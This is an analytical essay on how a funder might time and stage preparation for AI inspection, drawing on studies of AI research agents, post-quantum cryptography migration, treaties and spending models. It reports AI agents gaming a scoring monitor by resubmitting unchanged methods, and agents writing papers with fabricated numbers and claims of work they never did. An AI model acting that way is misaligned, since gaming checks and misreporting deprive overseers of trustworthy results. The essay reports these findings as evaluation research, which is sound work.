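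For the funder's inspection field, these conditions favour starting early on the negotiations and on training officials. Her case for paying people to do the technical research now is weaker, but that depends on whether AI systems will be able to do it.

### Research that a computer can score

AI systems do best when they can try an idea, get a score and try again. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) of Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on safety research. They asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

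For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the faulty model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

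The agents made progress on all ten faults. In every case their top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test they had never seen, and the methods the researchers chose kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times as large. Agents that worked towards only one safety test didn't find methods that carried over in this way, so the result depended on people having already built several good tests.

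Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop a single proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, and being able to repeat attempts cheaply is a large part of what makes AI useful in practice.

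Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference on average. That is some evidence that, for problems like these, the funder wouldn't lose much by leaving the choice of method to AI. It isn't evidence that the funder can also leave AI to choose what to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no target when a fault is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it. Other faults may appear only after an AI system has been working for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's general abilities, where feedback is easier to get.

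In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable system. The trained model scored 65% on a safety audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the small gap doesn't mean that 60 hours of AI work could replace most of Anthropic's training.

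A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. No cheating attempt became a reported method, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Some inspection research has the same structure. For instance, a program that detects banned AI training from a data centre's power use could be trained on recorded examples and scored within minutes. The funder might reasonably leave much of that work to AI and spend her money collecting the recordings.

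### Research without a score

The same AI model did much worse on open-ended research, where nobody could give it a score as it worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given unfamiliar data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of AI use to answer each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

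They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and some awkward equipment failures. Most of the project's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas also resembled the human authors' ideas.

The two agents' problems began when they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets. They got weak results and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Neither fundamentally changed direction after that, and both left more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiment they needed.

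Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But the graders found a few minor results interesting, so the agents might have been more useful as assistants than as authors.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from October, tested newer systems. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 projects cover subjects such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science, and all need only a computer. The scientists also set the conditions a successful paper would have to meet, and the agents could read these in advance. Nine agents each attempted every project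 with no time limit.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. In 114 of them, the judge found integrity problems, such as numbers that contradicted the agent's own records or claims about work it hadn't done. One agent planned a set of experiments but left four off the list it used to start them. It then checked its progress against that same list and concluded that all 41 were complete.

None of the 135 papers passed, but the agents were more capable than that result suggests, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. Almost all of the papers lacked a required file or record, while 83 missed the scientific targets. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 84% of the conditions specific to each project and passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the two earlier studies, satisfied 60% of the project conditions and never passed the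 integrity check. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 80% and passed the check four times.

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have graded its own work more leniently, which calls for some caution. Even so, the differences between older and newer systems suggest that the funder shouldn't base a ten-year plan on what AI can't do today. She can't infer from them when AI will meet the last conditions, which may be the hardest.

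The agents in these studies worked on questions that people had chosen. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own questions and wrote five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked the AI reviewers' ratings against human decisions.

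The strategy research that the Forum post proposes postponing is closer to these open-ended projects than to the ten faults with their automatic tests. Forethought's *Design sketches* notes that language models are inconsistent at judging how confident to be, and often fail to recognise unfamiliar situations. Past cases help least with some of the most important strategic questions. AI systems can practise forecasting by scoring their predictions once events have happened, but they may never be able to score an answer to how governments should share power after superintelligence.

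### What AI companies measure

AI companies have more experience of delegating research to AI than anyone else, and their own figures look more encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how AI was speeding up the company's research. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition of this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

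OpenAI also measured 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this is the amount of work people hand to agents. It doesn't mean the agents could replace three researchers. If a person gives ten agents the same task and uses the best answer, the measured work rises tenfold, but the useful output may rise only a little.

OpenAI's milestone is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, because people at OpenAI still decide what needs doing. An agent that reliably completes three-day tasks would greatly help a good researcher, who could notice after a task that the project wasn't making progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed also concerns people working with AI. A company can benefit from working this way long before it can leave a whole research programme to AI.

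### The cost of checking

Someone has to check whether an AI system's research is good. Suppose an expert needs two days to judge an AI-written paper and could answer the paper's question herself in 60 days. If a share q of the papers are good, she will spend an average of 2/q days judging papers to find one. Delegating saves her time only if more than one paper in 30 is good.

If no paper out of 135 succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 2%, which isn't enough. But that figure averages nine agents of very different quality. GPT-6 Astra wrote only 15 of the papers, and all 15 could easily fail even if its true success rate were 10%. At that rate, the expert would need 20 days instead of 60.

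AI reviewers could further reduce the work left for people by rejecting bad papers before a person sees them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer correctly rejected both papers through about fifteen rounds of revision. Since both papers were bad, the result doesn't show whether the reviewer can recognise a good paper or would reject everything.

Chen and colleagues' agents could make about 150 attempts per fault because a program scored each one and people had to study only the winners. No such program exists for strategy papers. If AI systems wrote a hundred times as many of these papers next year, government officials would have no more time to read them. The capacity for strategy research would rise a hundredfold only if somebody had first built reviewers that the officials had good reason to trust.

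## Work that pays off only when the technology is mature

Nobody needs a method for inspecting superhuman AI systems until such systems exist, but a method that takes ten years to develop won't be ready if work starts then. A funder would have to pay for years of work that looks useless, to meet a need that might never arise. The best-documented example of such work is cryptographers' three decades of preparation for a quantum computer that could break widely used encryption, which nobody has built yet.

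### New encryption for a machine that doesn't exist

When a browser contacts a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, and the bank proves its identity with a digital signature. RSA, a widely used public-key system, is safe only because ordinary computers can't factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. Quantum computers use quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, and in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large one factor these numbers efficiently. The algorithm would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA.

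The US government began organising a replacement 22 years later, in 2016, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new algorithms (Caballar, 2026, *Q-Day has already begun*). NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. In June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to adopt the new algorithms for agreeing keys in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. Full migration would follow in 2035, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. If agencies keep to this schedule, they will finish 19 years after NIST's call.

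NIST spent much of the eight years before 2024 letting outsiders attack the candidates. Nobody can prove that the new algorithms are secure, so confidence in them comes from many people trying to break them and failing. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates that didn't last. In 2022, researchers found an attack on one of them, SIKE, that doesn't need a quantum computer. The designers of another, HAWK, withdrew it in July 2026 after it had survived two rounds of evaluation. If governments had rushed to adopt either one, they would now have to replace it.

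Suppose NIST had waited for a clear sign of danger before starting. In May 2025, Craig Gidney estimated that a quantum computer could break RSA with a twentieth of the hardware he had thought necessary in 2019. NIST's call and the 2030 deadline are 14 years apart, so a programme that started after Gidney's estimate and moved at the same speed would reach the same point in 2039. Officials would probably move faster in an emergency, but that wouldn't give cryptographers more years to find a hidden weakness.

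### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems meant to keep data secret for a long time need new encryption well before a large quantum computer exists. Security specialists use a simple rule, Mosca's inequality, to work out whether an organisation is already late:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the organisation needs to switch to new encryption, and z is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break the old kind. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable too soon.

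The rule adds x, the number of years data must stay secret, to y, the number of years needed to switch to new encryption, because an adversary can record encrypted data today and decrypt it later. Suppose x is 10, y is 4, and z, the number of years until the current encryption can be broken, is 7. A message sent just before the switch, in year four, must stay secret until year fourteen, but anyone who recorded it can read it from year seven.

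Nobody knows z, so the table uses three dates from Project Eleven (2026), a company that studies the quantum threat to blockchains. Its early scenario is 2030, its baseline is 2033 and its late scenario is 2042. From each date, the table subtracts the year in which an organisation finishes switching. The result is the longest secrecy period for which all the organisation's data is safe.

| Switch completed | Quantum computer in 2030 | Quantum computer in 2033 | Quantum computer in 2042 |
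|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, the target of Google and the internet company Cloudflare | 1 year | 4 years | 13 years |
| 2030, the US deadline for agreeing keys in important systems | 0 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 2035, the US date for full migration | 5 years too late for any data | 2 years too late for any data | 7 years |

Hospitals often have to keep patient records for decades. If a record must stay secret for 25 years, a hospital would have had to switch by 2017, seven years before the standards existed, to be safe even in the 2042 scenario. Switching is still worthwhile, because a hospital that finishes in 2030 instead of 2035 fully protects five more years of records. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that the 2031 deadline was "way too late."

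Signatures are different because a forger can do nothing until the quantum computer exists. For most signatures x is therefore close to zero, and an organisation is late only if y is greater than z. Exceptions include devices that stay in service for 10 to 15 years and have a built-in signature check that nobody can update. Signatures are also harder to replace. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can already change how they agree keys at little cost, but that authentication remains difficult. In April, Cloudflare (2026) reported that more than 65% of human traffic to its network used the new encryption, up from just over half six months earlier (*State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*, 2025), but it still had to replace its authentication. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* gives priority to authentication because the switch has to be complete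 before the quantum computer arrives.

### How uncertain the quantum date is

Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. On average, the experts gave a 28% to 49% chance of a quantum computer that could break standard encryption within 10 years, and 51% to 70% within 15. The low and high figures come from a cautious and a generous reading of the same answers. A slower forecast by Iosif Gershteyn and Jacob Alber, summarised in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Researchers Forecast 60% Probability of Quantum Threat to Bitcoin Spending*, puts the chance at about one in six by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

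These forecasts differ by a factor of roughly two or three for 2035, but they can still lead to the same decision. Suppose a company finishes its switch in 2030 and has secrets worth $10 million that must stay protected until 2035. If switching earlier would remove the whole risk, it would be worth up to $1.7 million at a one-in-six chance and up to $4.9 million at 49%. The choice of forecast changes the decision only if switching earlier costs between those two amounts.

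Marin Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, explains why the survey is less precise than it looks. The cautious average for the next 10 years doubled from 14% in one year, but the number of respondents fell from 32 to 26, and in a group that small, two or three people changing their answers can noticeably move the average. No respondent was based in China, and several important papers appeared after the survey was conducted but before it was published. Mosca runs a quantum-security company and Ivezic a quantum consultancy, so both have a commercial interest in clients taking the threat seriously.

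The papers that Ivezic mentions brought the threat closer without anyone building a better machine. Researchers measure the size of a quantum computer in physical qubits, its basic hardware units. Existing machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand. Estimates of how many it would take to break common encryption have fallen quickly:

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time to break it |
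|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | RSA | Fewer than 1 million | Less than a week |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curves | Fewer than 500,000 | Minutes |
| October 2026 | RSA | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |

The last estimate, from Pappalardo's *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), isn't directly comparable with the others because it assumes a kind of qubit that never suffers one of the two main types of error. Babbush and colleagues, who made the March estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), considered another design that might need fewer than 100,000 qubits, but thought half a million simpler ones would probably be easier to build. Even without the October figure, someone who tracked only the hardware would have missed most of the change in the threat.

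Mosca's inequality also applies to AI inspection. Suppose governments want every AI chip to contain a meter that inspectors can read. If they need four years to agree on the rule, and chips stay in use for five years after purchase, some unmetered chips will still be running in 2035. That is three years before Ord's median date for transformative AI, but years after the dates that the AI Futures Project now considers likely.

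### Paying for a small first stage

The funder can also prepare in stages. A small first stage gives her the right, but not the obligation, to pay for a larger one later. Investors call this an option, and it is worth most when the future is uncertain and she will learn more before the large payment is due.

Suppose companies might one day run AI on optical chips, which calculate with light, and inspectors would then need new equipment. The funder sees a 20% chance of this. In the first stage of preparation, a small team would spend five years and $2 million working out how to inspect the chips. In the second, engineers would spend another five years and $20 million building the equipment and training inspectors. The funder values the finished system at $100 million if it is ready when the chips arrive and at nothing otherwise.

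In year five she will learn whether companies plan to use optical chips, which would then reach data centres in year ten at the earliest. If she hasn't started by then, her system won't be ready until year fifteen, and she sees a 25% chance that the chips will take that long.

| Plan | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to both stages now | 0.2 × 100 − 22 | −$2 million |
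| Pay for stage one now, and for stage two only if it is needed | 0.2 × (100 − 20) − 2 | $14 million |
| Wait five years, then start both stages if they are needed | 0.2 × (0.25 × 100 − 22) | $0.6 million |

The full project isn't worth buying today, but its first stage clearly is. More generally, let p be the chance that the technology arrives, w the chance that a late start would still finish in time, V the value of being ready and C the cost of stage one. If a late start would still be worth trying, paying for stage one now is better than waiting when:

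p × (1 − w) × V > (1 − p) × C

The left side, $15 million in the example, is the expected benefit of being ready when a late start would have failed. The right side, $1.6 million, is the expected waste if the technology never arrives.

Waiting is better if a late start has more than a 92% chance of succeeding, or if the chance of optical chips falls below about 2.6%. A small payment is therefore not always worthwhile, and funding a hundred unlikely technologies at $2 million each would cost $200 million.

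Stage one also loses its value if she learns nothing by year five. She would still see a 20% chance that optical chips were coming, so the second stage would cost $20 million for an expected benefit of $20 million. That investment would only break even, so she would not recover the $2 million she spent on stage one.

Secrecy can also make the staged plan less valuable. If there is a 40% chance that companies hide their plans until it is too late to begin stage two, the plan's expected gain falls from $14 million to $7.6 million. If optical chips were also 50% likely instead of 20%, the expected gain would be $28 million from committing to everything now and $22 million from the staged plan. AI companies already keep much of the evidence about their progress secret, so a funder who expects the technology to arrive may not be able to rely on a warning before paying for stage two.

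Cloudflare prepared for quantum computers in stages. It began exploring new encryption in 2017 and started preparing its migration in 2019. In 2022 it turned the encryption on for all the websites it serves, two years before NIST's standards were final. If quantum computing had stalled in 2018, Cloudflare could have stopped after a modest research project. In *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports that many businesses still haven't prepared, and that experts have begun to talk about limiting the damage.

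### Unfinished theory as instructions for AI researchers

Theoretical AI safety research has a similar structure if people do the first stage and AI systems do the second. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that such research can be worth doing even if people would need decades to finish it and advanced AI arrives long before then.

Once AI systems can do research, someone will have to tell them what to work on. They can pursue an existing research agenda, even an incomplete one, if people have explained its questions and early results clearly enough. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter. Nesov therefore thinks every clarification of an agenda before AI arrives gives people better control over what AI systems research afterwards. His main example is agent foundations,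 the theory MIRI worked on from 2014. He contrasts it with work on monitoring and controlling existing language models, because people can plausibly use that work soon anyway.

He claims that k, the share of value that survives AI's arrival, is well above zero for unfinished theory, so his argument doesn't depend on a late arrival. If researchers have a 50% chance of completing a theory in time, and an unfinished version is worth half as much as the complete one, the project keeps 75% of its value on average, rather than the 50% it would keep if unfinished work were worthless.

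Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on Nesov's essay, guesses that an early arrival reduces the usefulness of such work by a factor of about ten. With k at 0.1, the project in the example would keep 55% of its value, so the chance of AI taking over the work would add very little. He thinks deep theory takes time away from research on existing systems and AI policy, which could help sooner. The theory might also point in the wrong direction, and handing it to AI systems would then spread the mistake. He also suspects that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. He doesn't derive the factor of ten, but if it is right, theory is the better choice under an early arrival only if it would otherwise be at least ten times as valuable as the immediate alternative.

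Nikola Jurkovic accepts more of the argument but points out that someone has to choose the agenda. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their AI systems probably won't pursue it and the early work will be wasted. He therefore thinks theorists should focus on earning credibility and explaining how their work would make AI safer. They should also build good relations with the companies, which may need human experts to supervise many AI systems doing research. He thinks projects that are mostly engineering should wait until AI makes engineering cheap.

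John Wentworth doubts that company leaders will matter so much. He argues that several companies have nearly equal systems, and that outside researchers can pursue whatever they like as long as one of them keeps selling access. He thinks theorists should learn to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira replies that companies control most of the computing power and will keep more of it for their own research once AI can do that research. Thane Ruthenis adds that companies may stop selling their best systems if criminals could use them for hacking. If progress speeds up, a public system only 90 days behind the private one could be far less capable. A theorist planning this year's work can work independently and publish if Wentworth is right, but she needs allies inside a company if Teixeira and Ruthenis are right.

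Another commenter, Haiku, rejects the plan because the AI systems doing the research may themselves be misaligned. In a reply that partly answers this objection, a commenter recommends that people first develop ways to check whether an approach works, since they can safely hand over only research whose results they can judge. Theory that makes AI research easier to check would then be worth more than theory that only suggests more ideas.

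Nobody has tested Nesov's claim directly. Human ideas didn't help the agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but those agents had a program to score their work. Agent foundations has no such program, so good human direction could help more there. A funder could test this by giving one group of agents an unfinished agenda and another only the general problem, then asking experts to compare the results without knowing which group produced them.

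AI can make early theory more or less valuable, depending on which stage it speeds up. In the optical chip example, if AI cut the cost of the second stage from $20 million to $1 million, the staged plan's expected gain would rise from $14 million to $17.8 million. But if AI could do the first stage in a few weeks, a late start would nearly always succeed, so the funder should wait. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest if AI becomes good at developing theories before it becomes good at choosing which to develop.

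Some unfinished work doesn't depend on this order. One commenter compares alignment theory with research on ageing, much of which involves following people's health for decades. Even an AI system that understood biology perfectly couldn't go back to 2026 to take blood samples. Researchers in the funder's field could similarly record how AI companies behave under inspection, and later researchers could use those records whatever theory they preferred.

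### Agreements made before they bind anyone

Institutions can also be built before they are needed, and governments sometimes find it easier to agree while a technology is still remote. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and territorial claims on the Moon, and governments signed it two years before anyone walked there. The United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to fear that the other would reach the Moon first, so both gained from a rule that neither could own it. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space, although almost no such companies existed at the time.

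The 1967 Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years, perhaps partly because it required little. Missiles on land and in submarines already served most military purposes, so keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit was a smaller sacrifice for the United States and the Soviet Union than giving up those missiles would have been. This early agreement settled who could claim territory in space, but not the valuable question of whether companies may own what they mine on the Moon or an asteroid. A second agreement, in 1979, was meant to establish international control over such resources, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. In 2015, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own the resources they extract.

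In 2023, when its systems were much weaker, Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful ones if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise less than three years later, in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

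A pledge to pause can be easy for a company to make but hard to keep. Suppose a pause would cost the company $10 billion in lost business, and breaking the promise would cost it $2 billion in lost trust. While a pause seems unlikely, the company can gain goodwill by making the promise at little expected cost. When the time comes to pause, it saves $8 billion by breaking its word. An outsider therefore learns little about what the company will do from its willingness to sign early.

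Governments that sign a treaty face the same temptation, but their rivals have made the same promise. A country that put nuclear weapons in orbit could expect others to follow. Anthropic had promised to pause even if its competitors continued, so keeping its word could have meant losing business to less careful companies. It could also rewrite its policy without anyone else's consent, whereas a country must give a year's notice before leaving the Outer Space Treaty.

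The pledge may still have done some good before Anthropic dropped it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety policies within a year. Carrying out such policies requires staff who can test systems for dangerous abilities, and those people and their methods remain useful without the pledge.

US policy on encryption has become stricter as the threat has come closer. In 2022, the government aimed to remove as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible by 2035. The June 2026 order moved that date forward for the most important systems. One likely reason is that agencies protect their own secrets by switching encryption, whatever other countries do. They also had finished standards to switch to, which they lacked in 2022. The policy's main test will come around 2030, when agencies have to replace equipment that still works.

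These cases suggest that the funder could use the years before AI inspection becomes urgent to make commitments harder to abandon later. Her field could help several governments write the same inspection duty into law, train inspectors who don't work for the companies, and design the rules so that each country can see whether the others comply. Getting a company to sign a voluntary pledge would be quicker, but the pledge might lose its value just when she needs it.

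### Preparing for molecular nanotechnology

People can also prepare for a technology that doesn't arrive as expected. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything by placing atoms precisely. He warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". That year, he co-founded the Foresight Institute to help society prepare.

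By 2000, the institute had drafted safety guidelines for developers, including a rule against building self-copying machines that could survive in a natural environment. Four decades after Drexler's book, nobody has built the general-purpose molecular factories he described, so the guidelines have applied to almost nothing. Most of what companies sold as nanotechnology was new materials, such as coatings and very small particles. The urgent safety question was whether inhaling those particles could harm people, and answering it required toxicologists rather than experts on self-copying machines.

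Some of the early work clarified the original danger. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular factories wouldn't need free-living machines that copy themselves, so designers could leave them out. This modest amount of research was useful to later planners because it showed that accidental runaway replication was easier to avoid than deliberate misuse. But the frightening scenario had already shaped the public debate, and Drexler said he regretted using the phrase "grey goo".

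The people and general ideas proved more useful than the specific rules. Drexler later worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and the Foresight Institute now funds AI safety research. In 2002, Nick Bostrom used nanotechnology to illustrate the advice to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Biosecurity and AI researchers now apply the same idea to their own fields. These are the parts of the effort that people still remember, so it probably looks more productive than it was.

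The nanotechnology effort was also small, so the mistake cost little money. If governments had trained thousands of inspectors for molecular factories in the 1990s, they would have had to retrain or dismiss nearly all of them. Nanotechnology could still arrive, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, and the guidelines might then serve as a starting point. A funder in 1990 would have done best to pay a few people to understand the technology and wait for a working prototype before spending heavily.

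Organisations that replace their encryption may also be preparing for a quantum computer that is never built. If so, they will have spent money on algorithms they didn't need, many of which use larger keys and signatures. But to switch, they first have to list everywhere they use cryptography, and Żarski and colleagues advise them to build systems that let them swap algorithms quickly. They would need the list and these systems if someone found a way to break a current algorithm with an ordinary computer.

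## How fast to spend money when the date is unknown

The funder can save part of her budget instead of spending it all this year. The money she saves earns a return, and she will know more later about how to use it. But if advanced AI arrives while the money is still invested, it may be too late to buy anything useful. Suppose she invests $1 million for fifty years at 5% a year after inflation, which grows to about $11.5 million. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving each year and makes leftover money worthless, her savings have an expected value of about $6.9 million. If the chance is 5% a year, their expected value is about $880,000, less than she started with.

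### The case for patient giving

*How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents the economist Philip Trammell's case for investing now and letting people in the future decide how to spend the money, because they would have more of it and know more about what works. Trammell accepts that the investments could fail or later trustees could have worse values, but thinks the gains from waiting outweigh these risks.

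Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard formula for someone who makes spending decisions alone:

Share of the budget to spend each year = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the yearly return on savings and δ is the rate at which the spender discounts the future. A constant yearly chance that AI arrives and makes money useless has the same effect as δ. γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls as a year's spending grows. At γ = 1, every doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit. The table uses r = 5%.

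| Yearly chance that money becomes useless | Slowly diminishing returns (γ = 0.5) | γ = 1 | Quickly diminishing returns (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Keep saving | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 35% | 20% | 12.5% |

In the "keep saving" case, waiting another year is always better, so the formula has no solution. If the risk equals the return, the funder should spend 5% a year no matter how quickly returns diminish.

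Impatient funders can give a patient funder reason to save even more. They already spend more in the early years than she would like, so she gains more by saving for the years they neglect. In the simplest cases in Trammell (2020), patient funders spend nothing at first and impatient funders spend nothing later. Trammell found that a patient funder often does best by only investing, unless she is rich enough to subsidise the others' later spending.

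This argument assumes that there will be a long period in which to spend later. It can still hold when the median forecast is fairly early. When γ is 1 and the yearly risk changes over time, the best share to spend each year is one divided by the average number of years remaining. Ord's median is 12 years away, but his 10% chance of more than 100 years raises the average to about 35, which implies spending about 3% a year.

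The formula suits a charity that distributes malaria nets, because each year's spending does good soon afterwards. The value of preparing for advanced AI depends instead on how much useful work exists when it arrives, so a model has to account for how that work builds up and goes out of date.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built such a model for the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022. It imagines one funder who controls all the money for reducing risks from AI. She can spend it on research, which includes technical knowledge and trained researchers, or on influence over the people who develop AI. With Cook's central estimates for most of the constants, the three stocks change as follows:

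dM/dt = r × M − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = y^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

M is money, R is research and I is influence. The funder spends x a year on research and y on influence, and whatever she saves grows at rate r. Cook assumed r would start at 20%, because new donors were joining, and fall towards 8.5%.

The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 make returns diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, so spreading $100 million over two years produces 62% more than spending it in one. The last term in each of the lower two equations represents depreciation. Half of today's research would lose its relevance in about 23 years, but half of today's influence would disappear in less than three years, for instance because another company took the lead. Influence is easier to gain for someone who already has some, which is why the equation includes I^0.3.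 It also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, which c represents. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, P, which determines the chance of success, Q:

P = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (P − P₀)))

The second formula is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and makes extra preparedness most valuable when the odds are about even. P₀ is the preparedness needed for even odds, and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that gives the highest value of:

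U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

This sums the chance of success in each possible arrival year, weighted by p(t), the probability of arrival in that year. The last factor is a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

### What the model recommended in 2022

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk. The table gives the best average rate for 2022 to 2030 under nine combinations of arrival date and difficulty. The figures in brackets show how much higher U would be than if the funder always spent 4% a year. In the easy, medium and hard cases, the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 was 25%, 10% and 4%.

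| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

The figures for the hard cases with later dates are less exact than they look, because other passages of the essay give 6% for 2040 and either 6.5% or 9% for 2050.

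A funder can lose little by ignoring a high recommended spending rate. In the hard case with a 2030 median, spending about nine times as fast improves the result by only 12%, because the chance of success is low either way.

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes" on each, sometimes no more than that. When he later varied nearly all of them at random, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% a year before then and 6% after. He ran few samples, but these lower figures are a better guide for someone unsure about both the arrival date and the difficulty.

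Cook and Corlouer also built a second model, in which the funder has a general stock of capacity, such as skills, people and trust, and can use up some of it on direct work that soon becomes outdated. If the median arrival date is 2030, she should use 5% to 10% of her capacity each year. If the median is later, she should use at most about 3% a year and let the rest grow. In both models, the funder should spend heavily when AI is near, but a funder with more time should put most of her spending into things that last.

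Cook and Corlouer's inputs included an estimate that the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion available, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That estimate became wrong the following month, when FTX went bankrupt. A model with a steady 20% return can't represent the loss of half the capital in a few weeks. A funder who keeps most of her savings in one company's shares risks a similar loss.

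### Why difficulty raises early spending and lowers late spending

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI will probably arrive by 2030, but slower spending if it will probably arrive in 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve and the growth of savings together explain most of this reversal.

In the easy case, the world starts near the steep part of the curve that relates preparedness to the chance of success. Extra preparedness is already valuable, so the funder should spend steadily whatever the arrival date. In the hard case, the world starts on the flat part, where a unit of preparedness adds about a twentieth as much to the chance of success, and reaching a 50% chance takes nearly twelve times as much extra preparedness.

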